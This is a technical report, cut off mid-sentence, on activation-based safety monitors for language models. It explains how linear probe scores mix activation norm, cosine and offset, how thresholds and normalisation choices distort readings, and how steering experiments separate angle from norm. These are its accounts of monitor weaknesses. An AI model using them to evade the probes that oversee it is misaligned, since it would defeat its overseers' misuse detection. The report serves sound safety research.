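# Separating presence from intensity in activation-based safety monitors

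## How a monitor reads a concept from a model's activations

An activation-based safety monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works, and raises an alarm when they match a pattern linked to something unwanted, such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer. Its main attraction is low cost. Having a second, comparably capable language model read every conversation may double the bill, but the classifier adds almost no cost because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the misuse monitors that Google DeepMind runs in public versions of Gemini, its main language model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) covers a monitor that computes a harm score at each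 step of the model's writing, so that the system can intervene partway through an answer.

In both cases the decision comes down to one number and a threshold. Most of the difficulty lies in what that number measures.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the word "cat" becomes token 1777, and its vector starts with 0.41. These vectors often have more than a thousand entries. They then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability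 for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vector after layer 20 equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of the twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs so far. By then, a single word's vector can carry information about the whole passage before it. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running classifiers on live models, reports that the residual stream has become the standard place to attach them. In the rest of this report, an "activation" is the vector for one token at one layer.

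A concept can lie along any direction in the residual stream, so a monitor's builder has to find that direction from examples. There is no reason to expect a single entry, such as entry 417, to represent harm, because no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries.

### Finding a concept direction

To study the concept of harm, for example, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activation at each prompt's last token, at one fixed layer. Two standard methods turn these activations into a direction for harm.

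The simpler one is difference-in-means. It averages the harmful activations, averages the harmless ones, subtracts, and divides by the length of the result:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Suppose activations have only two entries. If the harmless average is (1, 2) and the harmful average is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the concept direction, (0.6, 0.8). The monitor then multiplies a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adds the products. The sum is the projection, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. The harmless average projects to 2.2 and the harmful average to 7.2, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 4.7.

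Logistic regression instead fits weights w and an offset b so that p = σ(w·h + b) matches the labels as closely as possible, where h is the activation and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing w by its length gives a direction. The two methods usually return different directions for the same data, because difference-in-means depends only on the two averages, while logistic regression also depends on how individual examples scatter around them. A classifier trained on activations is called a probe, and its output before any threshold is applied is the probe score.

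Neither method receives any information about degree. A prompt that asks for a rude limerick and one that asks for a nerve agent may both carry the label 1. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) acknowledge that plausibility comes in degrees, but they treat it as binary and count a statement as plausible if it is true. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a direction fitted to yes-or-no labels only has to separate two groups. The experimenter still has to test whether distance along it also tracks degree.

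Karlekar and colleagues point out that a direction learned in one setting often fails to separate examples in another. One of their test cases is harmful requests, either stated plainly or framed as role-play or hypotheticals. The direction may fail because it captured something that only correlated with harm in the training set, or because the model encodes harm differently in the two settings.

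The projection also depends on the activation's length (its norm) and how closely the activation points along the direction (its cosine). The activations (2, 2) and (4, 4) point the same way but project to 2.8 and 5.6, on opposite sides of the cut-off.

### From scores to alarms

A monitor consists of a probe, a rule for combining the probe's token scores, and a threshold. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe scores every token of a prompt at a middle layer, and the monitor averages the scores, adds the offset and compares the total with the threshold. If the total exceeds the threshold, the system can take a protective step instead of continuing the answer. Their best arrangement uses two thresholds. The monitor lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends those in between to a full language model for a second check.

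A count table shows how researchers grade such a monitor. Suppose it scores 110 messages, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Score | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Below 3 | 1 | 80 |

With the threshold at 6, the monitor flags 6 of the 10 dangerous messages, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 60%, and 2 of the 100 harmless ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 2%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises the TPR to 90% and the FPR to 20%.

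A third measure, AUROC, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. The table contains 1,000 such pairs. The dangerous message scores higher in 901 of them, counting each pair in the same band as half, which gives an AUROC of about 0.90. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or compressing them without changing their order would leave it at 0.90. A good AUROC therefore shows that the scores usually rank dangerous messages above harmless ones, but not what the difference between a 4 and an 8 means.

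### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for all this is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that made the phrase popular. On their account, when several features (roughly, concepts) are active at once, the activation is a weighted sum

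x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

in which each W is a feature's direction and each x is the value with which the feature "activates". The definition leaves open what x is a value of.

Later writers have filled that gap in different ways. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, called its definition confusing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) because it had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He preferred the second claim, which requires, among other things, that scaling a feature's vector represents the same feature at a different intensity. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that the projection "approximately measures the strength of the feature". Braun is more careful, and lists scalability, meaning that strength rises steadily with distance along the direction, as an additional property that a direction may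 or may not have. Scalability seems natural for size or sentiment, but he allows that magnitude may mean something else for categories with no order, such as languages or animals. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that researchers still have not agreed on the correct formulation.

The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that the hypothesis makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. One case they describe shows how much probe accuracy depends on the choice of concept. Researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and probed it for the colour of each piece, with 62–75% accuracy. When they instead probed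 for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues also stress that a probe can show that information is available in an activation but not that the model uses it, a distinction that much of the field blurs. Researchers usually test for use by steering, which means changing activations along a direction while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known case in which Anthropic set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model's responses identified it as the bridge.

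Researchers found that feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction has a number showing how active it is. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) leaves the size of that number out of its default analysis, on the grounds that nobody yet understands it well.

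Models appear to store more features than their activations have entries, so the features' directions must overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a probe for one feature therefore also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it, which makes the reading too high or too low. A danger probe might score a pharmacology lecture above a cookery lesson because of this overlap, even though neither contains any danger.

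### Four readings of a high score

Even without such interference, a high score can mean at least four things. For example, a user might ask an assistant about taking a medicine while a monitor looks for danger to the user.

| Message | Is there danger? | How grave? | How sure can one be? | How much of the message concerns it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with breakfast | No | – | Very | – |
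| Ibuprofen on an empty stomach | Yes | Mild: stomach upset | Fairly | All |
| Ibuprofen with a blood thinner | Yes | Serious: bleeding | Very | All |
| An unlabelled white pill with a blood thinner | Depends on the pill | Possibly serious | Not at all | All |
| Two pages of holiday plans, with one line about ibuprofen and a blood thinner | Yes | Serious: bleeding | Very | One line |

Presence is whether the concept applies at all. For a graded concept, someone has to decide how much is enough to count, and many people would not count a mild stomach upset as danger. Intensity is the degree to which the concept applies, which here means how grave the danger is. Confidence is the probability that the concept applies. It differs from intensity in the unlabelled pill example, where the harm might be severe but nobody can tell from the message whether there is any. Salience is how much of the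 model's processing, at a token or over a passage, concerns the concept. The holiday message describes the same danger as the blood-thinner question, but little of its text is about that danger.

"Confidence" can refer to the proportion of messages with a given monitor score that turn out to be dangerous, or to the model's own estimate, encoded somewhere in its activations. These can differ. For example, a monitor could be highly confident that the model is very uncertain what the white pill is. The choice of training labels also matters. Bertolazzi and colleagues sort their examples by the model's answers rather than by the facts because they want a direction for what the model takes to be true.

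Researchers use all four readings, often without arguing for them. Karlekar and colleagues say that measuring along a concept direction quantifies the concept's presence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also takes high activation magnitude to imply high presence, but warns that a later layer may cancel the feature out. Olah writes in terms of intensity. Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold design reads the score as confidence, treating a middling score as a sign of uncertainty. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) states that magnitude encodes confidence, but this claim is about individual entries of a model's final vector, not projections onto a concept direction. In its experiment, replacing every entry with only its sign kept 56–94% of the model's accuracy on next-token prediction, which seems to be better evidence about what information the signs carry than about what the magnitudes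 mean.

Beckmann and Queloz come closest to addressing the problem. They propose that the meaning of activation size depends on the concept. For properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, it should correspond to the degree. For entities and all-or-nothing properties, it should be read as how far the input "provides evidence for, or renders salient" the thing in question. This is sensible, but the second reading combines evidence and salience, which a monitor has to distinguish. The white pill message is entirely about a possible danger but provides only weak evidence of it. The holiday plans provide strong evidence of a danger, but in just one line. An operator would probably want the assistant to ask a question in the first case and give a clear warning in the second, and the assistant could not choose between them using a single number that was the same for both.

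This leaves open what a larger score means for a given concept in a given model, and whether a monitor should apply a threshold to the projection, the cosine, or both.

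## How norm, angle and offset combine in a probe score

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b. The first term equals the length of the weight vector w, times the length of h, times the cosine of the angle between them:

score = w·h + b = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ + b

The length ‖w‖ and the offset b belong to the probe and stay the same for every message. Only the norm ‖h‖ and the cosine vary from one activation to the next, and their product is the projection onto the concept direction w/‖w‖. The score is therefore a rescaled and shifted projection:

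score = ‖w‖ × projection + b

The probe score is zero where the activation's projection onto the direction of w equals −b/‖w‖, and these points form the probe's boundary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes the score as the signed distance from that boundary, multiplied by the length of w. Moving an activation any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

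### Two quantities called magnitude

Researchers use "magnitude" both for the norm of a whole activation and for its projection onto one concept direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use the word for the norm, whereas a claim that a feature's magnitude shows its strength is about the projection. Pythagoras' theorem connects the two:

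norm² = projection² + rest²

The "rest" is the length of everything at right angles to the concept direction, such as topic, language and grammar. Four made-up activations show how far the measures can come apart:

| Activation | Norm | Cosine | Projection | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 19.1 |
| B | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 59.7 |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 19.9 |
| D | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.9 |

A and B have the same projection, so any probe that uses this direction gives them the same score, whatever its offset and weight norm, even though A's cosine is three times B's. B and C have the same cosine, but B's projection is three times C's. D has the highest cosine, although it is the shortest of the four.

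B extends as far along the concept direction as A does, and about three times as far in other directions. If the concept is danger, it is not clear from the geometry alone whether B is as dangerous as A, or less dangerous because danger makes up a smaller share of it. That depends partly on whether models store concepts in an activation's direction or its norm, which has to be tested experimentally.

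### Why the raw score has no natural unit

Suppose one probe has ‖w‖ = 0.5 and b = −2, and a second probe with the same direction has ‖w‖ = 2 and b = −8. Both have their boundary at a projection of 4. The first gives A, B, C and D the scores 1, 1, −1 and 0, and the second gives them 4, 4, −4 and 0. Both probes rank the activations in the same order, with A and B above the boundary, C below it and D on it. But if the builder converts the scores to probabilities with σ, as in logistic regression, the first probe gives A a probability of 73% and the second gives it 98%.

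The length of w depends heavily on a setting the builder chooses. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making w longer, because that pushes every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1. Perfect separation is normal for these probes, because a separating boundary almost always exists when activations have more entries than there are training examples, even if the labels are random. Tsatsos, for example, trains on at most 450 prompts, with activations of 3,584 to 5,120 entries.

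What stops w from growing is regularisation, a penalty on its squared length. A parameter called C controls the penalty, with a smaller C shrinking the weights more. Tsatsos uses C = 1, the default in the software library scikit-learn, and Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, use the same value. A probability of 98% may therefore owe a good deal to a software default. (Changing C usually turns w a little as well, so real probes rarely match as neatly as the two above.)

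The offset is partly arbitrary too, because it depends on the mix of training examples. Training on ten harmless prompts for every harmful one, instead of equal numbers, lowers b by roughly 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The offset also makes ratios of scores meaningless. If A were twice as long, its projection would double from 6 to 12, but its score on the first probe would quadruple from 1 to 4.

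The last step of difference-in-means divides the direction by its length, so ‖w‖ does not scale the score. The score is then a projection in the activation's units, but those units differ between models, layers and tokens.

### How much norms vary

Sun and colleagues measured the average activation norm in three chat models of similar size, at a late layer and at the last token before the model's reply. It was 39.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, 783.2 in Qwen-3-8B and 22.7 in Mistral-7B. For an activation of average norm, a projection of 6 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.15 in Llama, less than 0.01 in Qwen and 0.26 in Mistral, so a projection threshold set on one model can't be reused on another.

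Within each of these models, the norms at that token varied little, with a standard deviation of 9–11% of the average. Aparin and Gaintseva took the same kind of measurement in seven models, three quarters of the way through the layers, using ten collections of text. These are their figures for four of the models:

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
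| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction tuning | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |

The very large figures for "all prompt tokens" come mostly from the start of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a far larger norm than the others. It acts as an attention sink, meaning that later tokens attend to it heavily almost regardless of its content. One such token can produce figures this large. If 99 tokens have a norm of 20 and the first has a norm of 1,000, the standard deviation is 327% of the average. The first token's activation also contains no information about the rest of the prompt, because each token in these models receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. A monitor that scores each token should probably skip the first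 one.

Gemma-2-9B-it is the exception at the last prompt token, where its variation ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because the model rescales each module's output before adding it to the residual stream.

The choice between projection and cosine matters more when activation norms vary widely. B's norm is three times A's, as it would be if their norms were 1.5 and 0.5 times the average. At the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of those norms would be about six standard deviations from the average, so such a pair should be very rare, and projection and cosine will rank messages in nearly the same order. In Gemma-2-9B-it, each would be about one standard deviation away, and the two rankings could differ greatly. The rankings could also differ in any model if the monitor compares tokens from different parts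 of a prompt.

Norms also grow with depth, as one might expect since the residual stream is a running sum, so a threshold from layer 15 will not suit layer 25. Tsatsos notes that, for Qwen and Llama models, the HuggingFace software returns the raw residual stream for every layer except the last, where it returns the vector after a final normalisation. A builder who moves a probe to the last layer therefore changes the scale of its inputs, perhaps without noticing.

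### What each correction removes

Builders often adjust activations before training a probe or computing a cosine. Centring subtracts the average activation. Standardising also divides each entry by its standard deviation over the training examples. Normalising divides each activation by its own norm, which gives it a length of 1.

| Correction | What it removes | Effect on a linear probe | Effect on a cosine |
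|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | The average activation | None, once the offset adjusts | Can be large |
| Standardising each entry | The average, and differences in spread between entries | The same scores remain possible, but training chooses different weights | Can be large |
| Dividing by the norm | Differences in length between activations | Replaces the projection with the cosine | None |

Centring the activations makes no difference to a linear probe because w·(h − m) + b equals w·h + (b − w·m), where m is the average activation and b − w·m is another constant offset.

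Standardising activations does not let a linear probe produce any new scores, but it does change which probe training finds. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry, and adjusting the offset, turns a probe for standardised activations into one that gives identical scores on raw activations. Suppose two entries are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the other of 1. To move the score by one point per standard deviation, the first needs a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 1. The penalty on squared weights is then 10,000 times larger for the second, so training on raw activations favours entries with larger standard deviations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the more general point that a probe trained without the penalty can adapt to any invertible linear change of coordinates,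 while with the penalty the result is unaffected only by changes that preserve all lengths, such as rotations.

Dividing by the norm is more drastic because it divides each activation by a different number, which no choice of w and b can reproduce. B and C become indistinguishable along the concept direction, while A and B separate. A fixed cut-off on the cosine is the same as a cut-off on the projection that rises in proportion to the norm. For example, a cosine above 0.2 requires a projection above 4 when the norm is 20, and above 12 when the norm is 60.

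The cosine has a practical advantage, since it always lies between −1 and 1. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose it over the projection because they were comparing features from several methods, and the projections would have been on different scales. But how strong an alignment a given cosine indicates depends on how the activations are distributed. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.1 would be a strong alignment by that standard. Sun and colleagues, however, found that randomly chosen pairs of real activations had average cosines of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.21 in their three models, which suggests that the activations in each model share a large component.

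### Cosines depend on the origin

A common component affects cosines because a cosine measures angles from the origin, the point where every entry is zero. The previous section's example had a harmless average of (1, 2), a harmful average of (4, 6) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have nearly equal cosines with that direction, 0.98 and 1.00. If the origin moves to the midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 4), the cosines become −1 and 1. The gap between their projections is 5 with either origin.

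In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how badly a constant offset can distort a cosine. They tested ways to judge whether a text description fits a unit in a network. One way is to take the cosine between a list of the unit's activations on each input and a list of whether the described concept is present in each input. A monitor uses the cosine differently, but the algebra is the same. They added 1 to every activation in a model trained on pictures of birds, and the cosine's success at picking out the correct descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table of results (their text gives 0.99 and 0.01). On this scale, 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. None of the other measures changed, including Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after centring. Oikarinen and colleagues count this against the cosine, because a unit's average activation has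 no functional importance when the next layer's offsets can absorb it.

The cosine between raw activations depends on the origin, as the bird test demonstrates, but *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) defends the cosine partly on the grounds that it does not require "an origin-dependent frame". Its method chooses a direction for refusal by adding each candidate to activations from harmless prompts, removing it from activations from harmful ones, and using cosines to check whether each group comes to resemble the other. The paper reports unusually high cosines between harmful and harmless activations in Gemma-2-27B-IT, and suggests that a good refusal direction might be very hard to extract from that model. However, a large common component would produce the same high cosines even if the two groups were easy to separate.

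Centring fixes this but requires choosing which average to subtract. The average of a training set that is half harmful lies between the harmful and harmless groups, while the average of real traffic, which is nearly all harmless, lies close to the harmless group. The same message can have quite different cosines depending on which average is subtracted, so a monitor that uses cosines has to store that average along with its direction and threshold.

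### A few large entries can dominate

Residual streams usually contain a few entries with very large values, and these can dominate a raw cosine. For example, suppose two vectors of 1,001 entries both have 100 in the first entry, and the remaining 1,000 entries are each 1 or −1, with opposite signs in the two vectors. Their cosine is 0.82, even though they disagree in all but one entry. Dividing the first entry by 100 in both vectors lowers the cosine to almost −1.

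Tsatsos encountered this problem when comparing the direction for unsafe requests in a base model with the direction in models trained further from it. For one family of models, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set, and Tsatsos declined to interpret them. After standardisation, switching between two reasonable ways of scaling the entries changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers used.

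Centring and rescaling do not make the cosine between two whole activations a good test for a particular concept. Sun and colleagues had their three models play 30 different personas and tried to tell from the activations which persona was in use. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. A method that looked for the most similar activations by cosine reached only 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Centring changed the cosine results by less than 0.005, and using ordinary distance, which does depend on the norm, changed them by at most 0.02. Keeping only ten directions derived from the probe's weights raised them by 0.11 to 0.14. So the main trouble seems to have been that most of the variation between activations had little to do with persona. (On a test of sentiment in single sentences, keeping only a few such directions raised the result by 0.01 in one model and lowered it in the other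 two.)

A monitor has less of this problem because it compares each activation with a concept direction, and unrelated variation at right angles to that direction does not affect the projection. That variation does affect the cosine, which divides the projection by the norm of the whole activation.

### Reading a concept and writing it

So far, one direction has served both to detect a concept and to represent it, but the two directions can differ. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. They illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors overlap.

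Suppose a model represents "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high because the happy vector adds 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) give exactly 2 because they are at right angles to the happy vector. The best direction for reading "cat" is therefore about 37 degrees from the cat vector.

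Garg and colleagues prove that the gap can be far larger. They construct cases in which every feature can be read with little error, although its representation and probe vectors are almost at right angles. They do this by adding one long vector to all the representation vectors and a different long vector to all the probe vectors. They also prove that if reading is nearly perfect and no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least about 1/γ². The longest vector in the cat example has length 1.25, so the cosine must be at least 0.64, and it is 0.8. When all the lengths are close to 1, the two directions nearly coincide.

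Yao and colleagues draw a similar distinction by considering a change of coordinates. Suppose the vector added to an activation and the probe's weights are both (1, 1). If someone doubles the first entry of every activation, the added vector becomes (2, 1), but the weights must become (0.5, 1) to keep the scores the same. The two now point in different directions, although the model's behaviour need not have changed. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so they are easy to treat as interchangeable.

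This helps explain why difference-in-means and logistic regression return different directions. Difference-in-means estimates how activations move when the concept is present, which is closer to writing than to reading. Logistic regression fits the weights that best separate the examples, and those weights can cancel out overlapping features. In the cat example, if happiness were equally common with and without cats, difference-in-means would return (1, 0) and overestimate "cat" in every happy text. So a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added may not be the best one for a monitor to read.

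Steering strengths are as hard to compare as probe scores. Yao and colleagues note that one well-known steering method rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours while another leaves them unscaled, so the same coefficient can represent different strengths. Even with a direction of length 1, the effect depends on the activation. Adding 10 units along the concept direction raises the projections of A and B equally, from 6 to 16, but it raises A's cosine from 0.3 to 0.64 and B's only from 0.1 to 0.26. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 5 units for A and 28 for B, according to a formula that Aparin and Gaintseva derive.

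## Whether a concept is stored in an activation's direction or its norm

A projection is the norm times the cosine, so one way to find out which of the two carries a concept is to remove one and check whether a probe still works. Aparin and Gaintseva did this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA (is an answer true?), CivilComments (is an online comment toxic?), and SST-2 and IMDB (is a film review positive?). For each model and dataset they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, one on the activations divided by their norms, and one on the norms alone. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracies were:

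| Dataset | Raw activation | Divided by its norm | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Dividing each activation by its norm changed the accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm alone scored no higher than 58% on any dataset, where guessing would score about 50%. It did slightly better than guessing on TruthfulQA in all seven models, which may be a faint signal.

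This result is weaker evidence for the Llama and Qwen models, because their norms at the last prompt token vary so little that dividing by them can't change much. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary far more. Its probes were the weakest of the seven models on every dataset, but removing the norm lowered their average accuracy only from 67.6% to 67.2%, and the norm alone scored 49.6%. So norms can vary widely without carrying the concept. For yes-or-no detection of these concepts, probes on raw and normalised activations seem to work about equally well.

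Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, ran the same comparison for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in Pythia-410M, a small research model. The full activation gave an accuracy of 82.3%, the direction alone 81.6% and the norm alone 29.7%, against 16.7% for guessing. The gap between the full activation and the direction is wider in their layer-by-layer results, which average 91.6% and 79.9%. This need not mean that the norm carries information. Norms in this model's middle layers are around 20, so dividing by them makes every entry about 20 times smaller, and any penalty on squared weights then restricts the probe much more. The norm alone did best in the first few layers and the last one. From layer 8 to layer 20 it scored 19–20%, close to guessing.

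A large norm can also be unrelated to the text's content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines "massive activations", the extremely large values that models produce at certain tokens. Once they appear, the norm and direction of those tokens' activations stay nearly the same across the following layers, whatever the input.

### Steering to a set angle

Steering can test whether the model uses the norm. But the standard method, which adds a multiple of the concept direction, changes both the norm and the cosine, so it can't separate their effects.

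Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, instead rotate the activation to any chosen angle within a plane that contains the concept direction, without changing its norm. Their main argument is that modern models normalise activations before using them, which they take to mean that direction is "the core representational unit". *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also restores the norm after steering, partly because norms at a fixed layer differ little between inputs (Gemma-2-9B-it is an exception). *Steering Geometry* (2026) includes a more selective version that rotates an activation only if it points far enough towards the opposite of the target. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a rotation worked better on harmful prompts than an additive change of matched size.

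None of this shows whether keeping the norm is what helps. To test that, Aparin and Gaintseva compare six methods using one concept direction for each model and dataset. They write an activation h as

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

where r is the norm, s the concept direction, c the cosine, and v a vector of length 1 that points along everything at right angles to s. Setting the cosine to a chosen value γ, without changing the norm, means replacing c with γ:

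h′ = r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

Multiplying the result by a factor β changes the norm and leaves the cosine at γ:

h′ = βr(γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

Activation A from the previous section has a norm of 20, a cosine of 0.3, a projection of 6 and a rest of 19.1. Setting γ to 0.7 raises the projection to 14 and shrinks the rest to 14.3. Also setting β to 1.2 raises the norm to 24, the projection to 16.8 and the rest to 17.1. Adding 12.7 units along s to the original activation would also give a cosine of 0.7. This would leave the rest at 19.1 but raise the norm to 26.7.

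| Method | Keeps the norm? | Gives every token the same cosine? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount | No | No |
| Add a fixed amount, then restore the norm | Yes | No |
| Add whatever each token needs to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Rotate each token to γ | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Rotate each token to γ, then multiply by β | No, unless β = 1 | Yes |

For the three methods that treat all tokens alike, they tuned the strength until the average cosine matched the target. They steered three quarters of the way through each model. To check whether steering had its intended effect, they used a task metric, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, and reported it as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity.

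Adding the amount required at each token and rotating to γ reach the same cosine at every token and differ only in norm. The two methods performed alike at low strengths, but at high strengths rotation raised perplexity much more and usually reduced accuracy more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their effect on the task metric at high strengths was about the same on average.

Varying β isolates the norm more cleanly:

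| Target cosine | Perplexity multiple, norm kept | Perplexity multiple, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, norm kept (points) | Task gain, norm × 1.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, raising the norm by a fifth cut perplexity about 1.8-fold, and perplexity fell in all 70 of their test runs at that strength. Across the β values they tried, from 0.9 to 1.2, the task metric moved by at most 2.5 points. They conclude that the angle controls meaning and the norm controls stability.

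That seems broadly right, with two reservations. First, the largest benefit comes at a strength nobody would use, since a perplexity 83.5 times the baseline still means badly damaged text. At a strength of 0.3, which already gives most of the task gain, the norm made almost no difference. Second, the task metric moved little in absolute terms, but the whole gain at 0.7 was only 3.5 points, so a further 1.4 from the larger norm is not negligible.

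In another comparison, Aparin and Gaintseva found that adding a fixed amount gave much the same results whether or not they restored the norm afterwards, even though those two methods also differ only in norm. Rotating every token by the same angle kept the norm too, but at high strengths it was far more damaging than adding a fixed amount and restoring the norm. They attribute the difference to how the change in angle is spread over the tokens. The first token, an attention sink, may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models, its norm is so large that adding 10 units hardly turns it, while a rotation turns it as far as any other token, which could do a lot of harm.

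The norm and the cosine together leave most of an activation unspecified. In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by a further 22–23%. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, work out which activation with a given norm and cosine disturbs other features least. The shortest rotation achieves this if those features point evenly in all directions, but in real models they cluster, so two changes that produce the same cosine can do different amounts of damage. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as their measure of this damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

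### What layer normalisation does with the norm

The norm can matter for stability without storing any concept because of the way these models use layer normalisation. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, write one layer as

Y = X + SA(LN(X))

X′ = Y + MLP(LN(Y))

where SA is the attention module and LN is layer normalisation. Their own models are small ones that classify 3D shapes, but the main language models have the same structure. Each module receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, and its output goes back into the original, which nothing has normalised.

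*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks LayerNorm, the original version, into three steps. LayerNorm removes the activation's component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), divides what remains by its norm, and multiplies the result by √d, where d is the number of entries. RMSNorm, the version in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, skips the first step. Both then multiply each entry by a learned constant, and LayerNorm also adds a learned constant to each entry. The module therefore receives almost the same vector whether the activation's norm was 20 or 2,000 (a tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes a negligible difference), and it cannot recover the original norm.

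This has a useful consequence. Suppose a module applies weights w to an activation that RMSNorm has normalised, and let g be the list of learned constants. The result is

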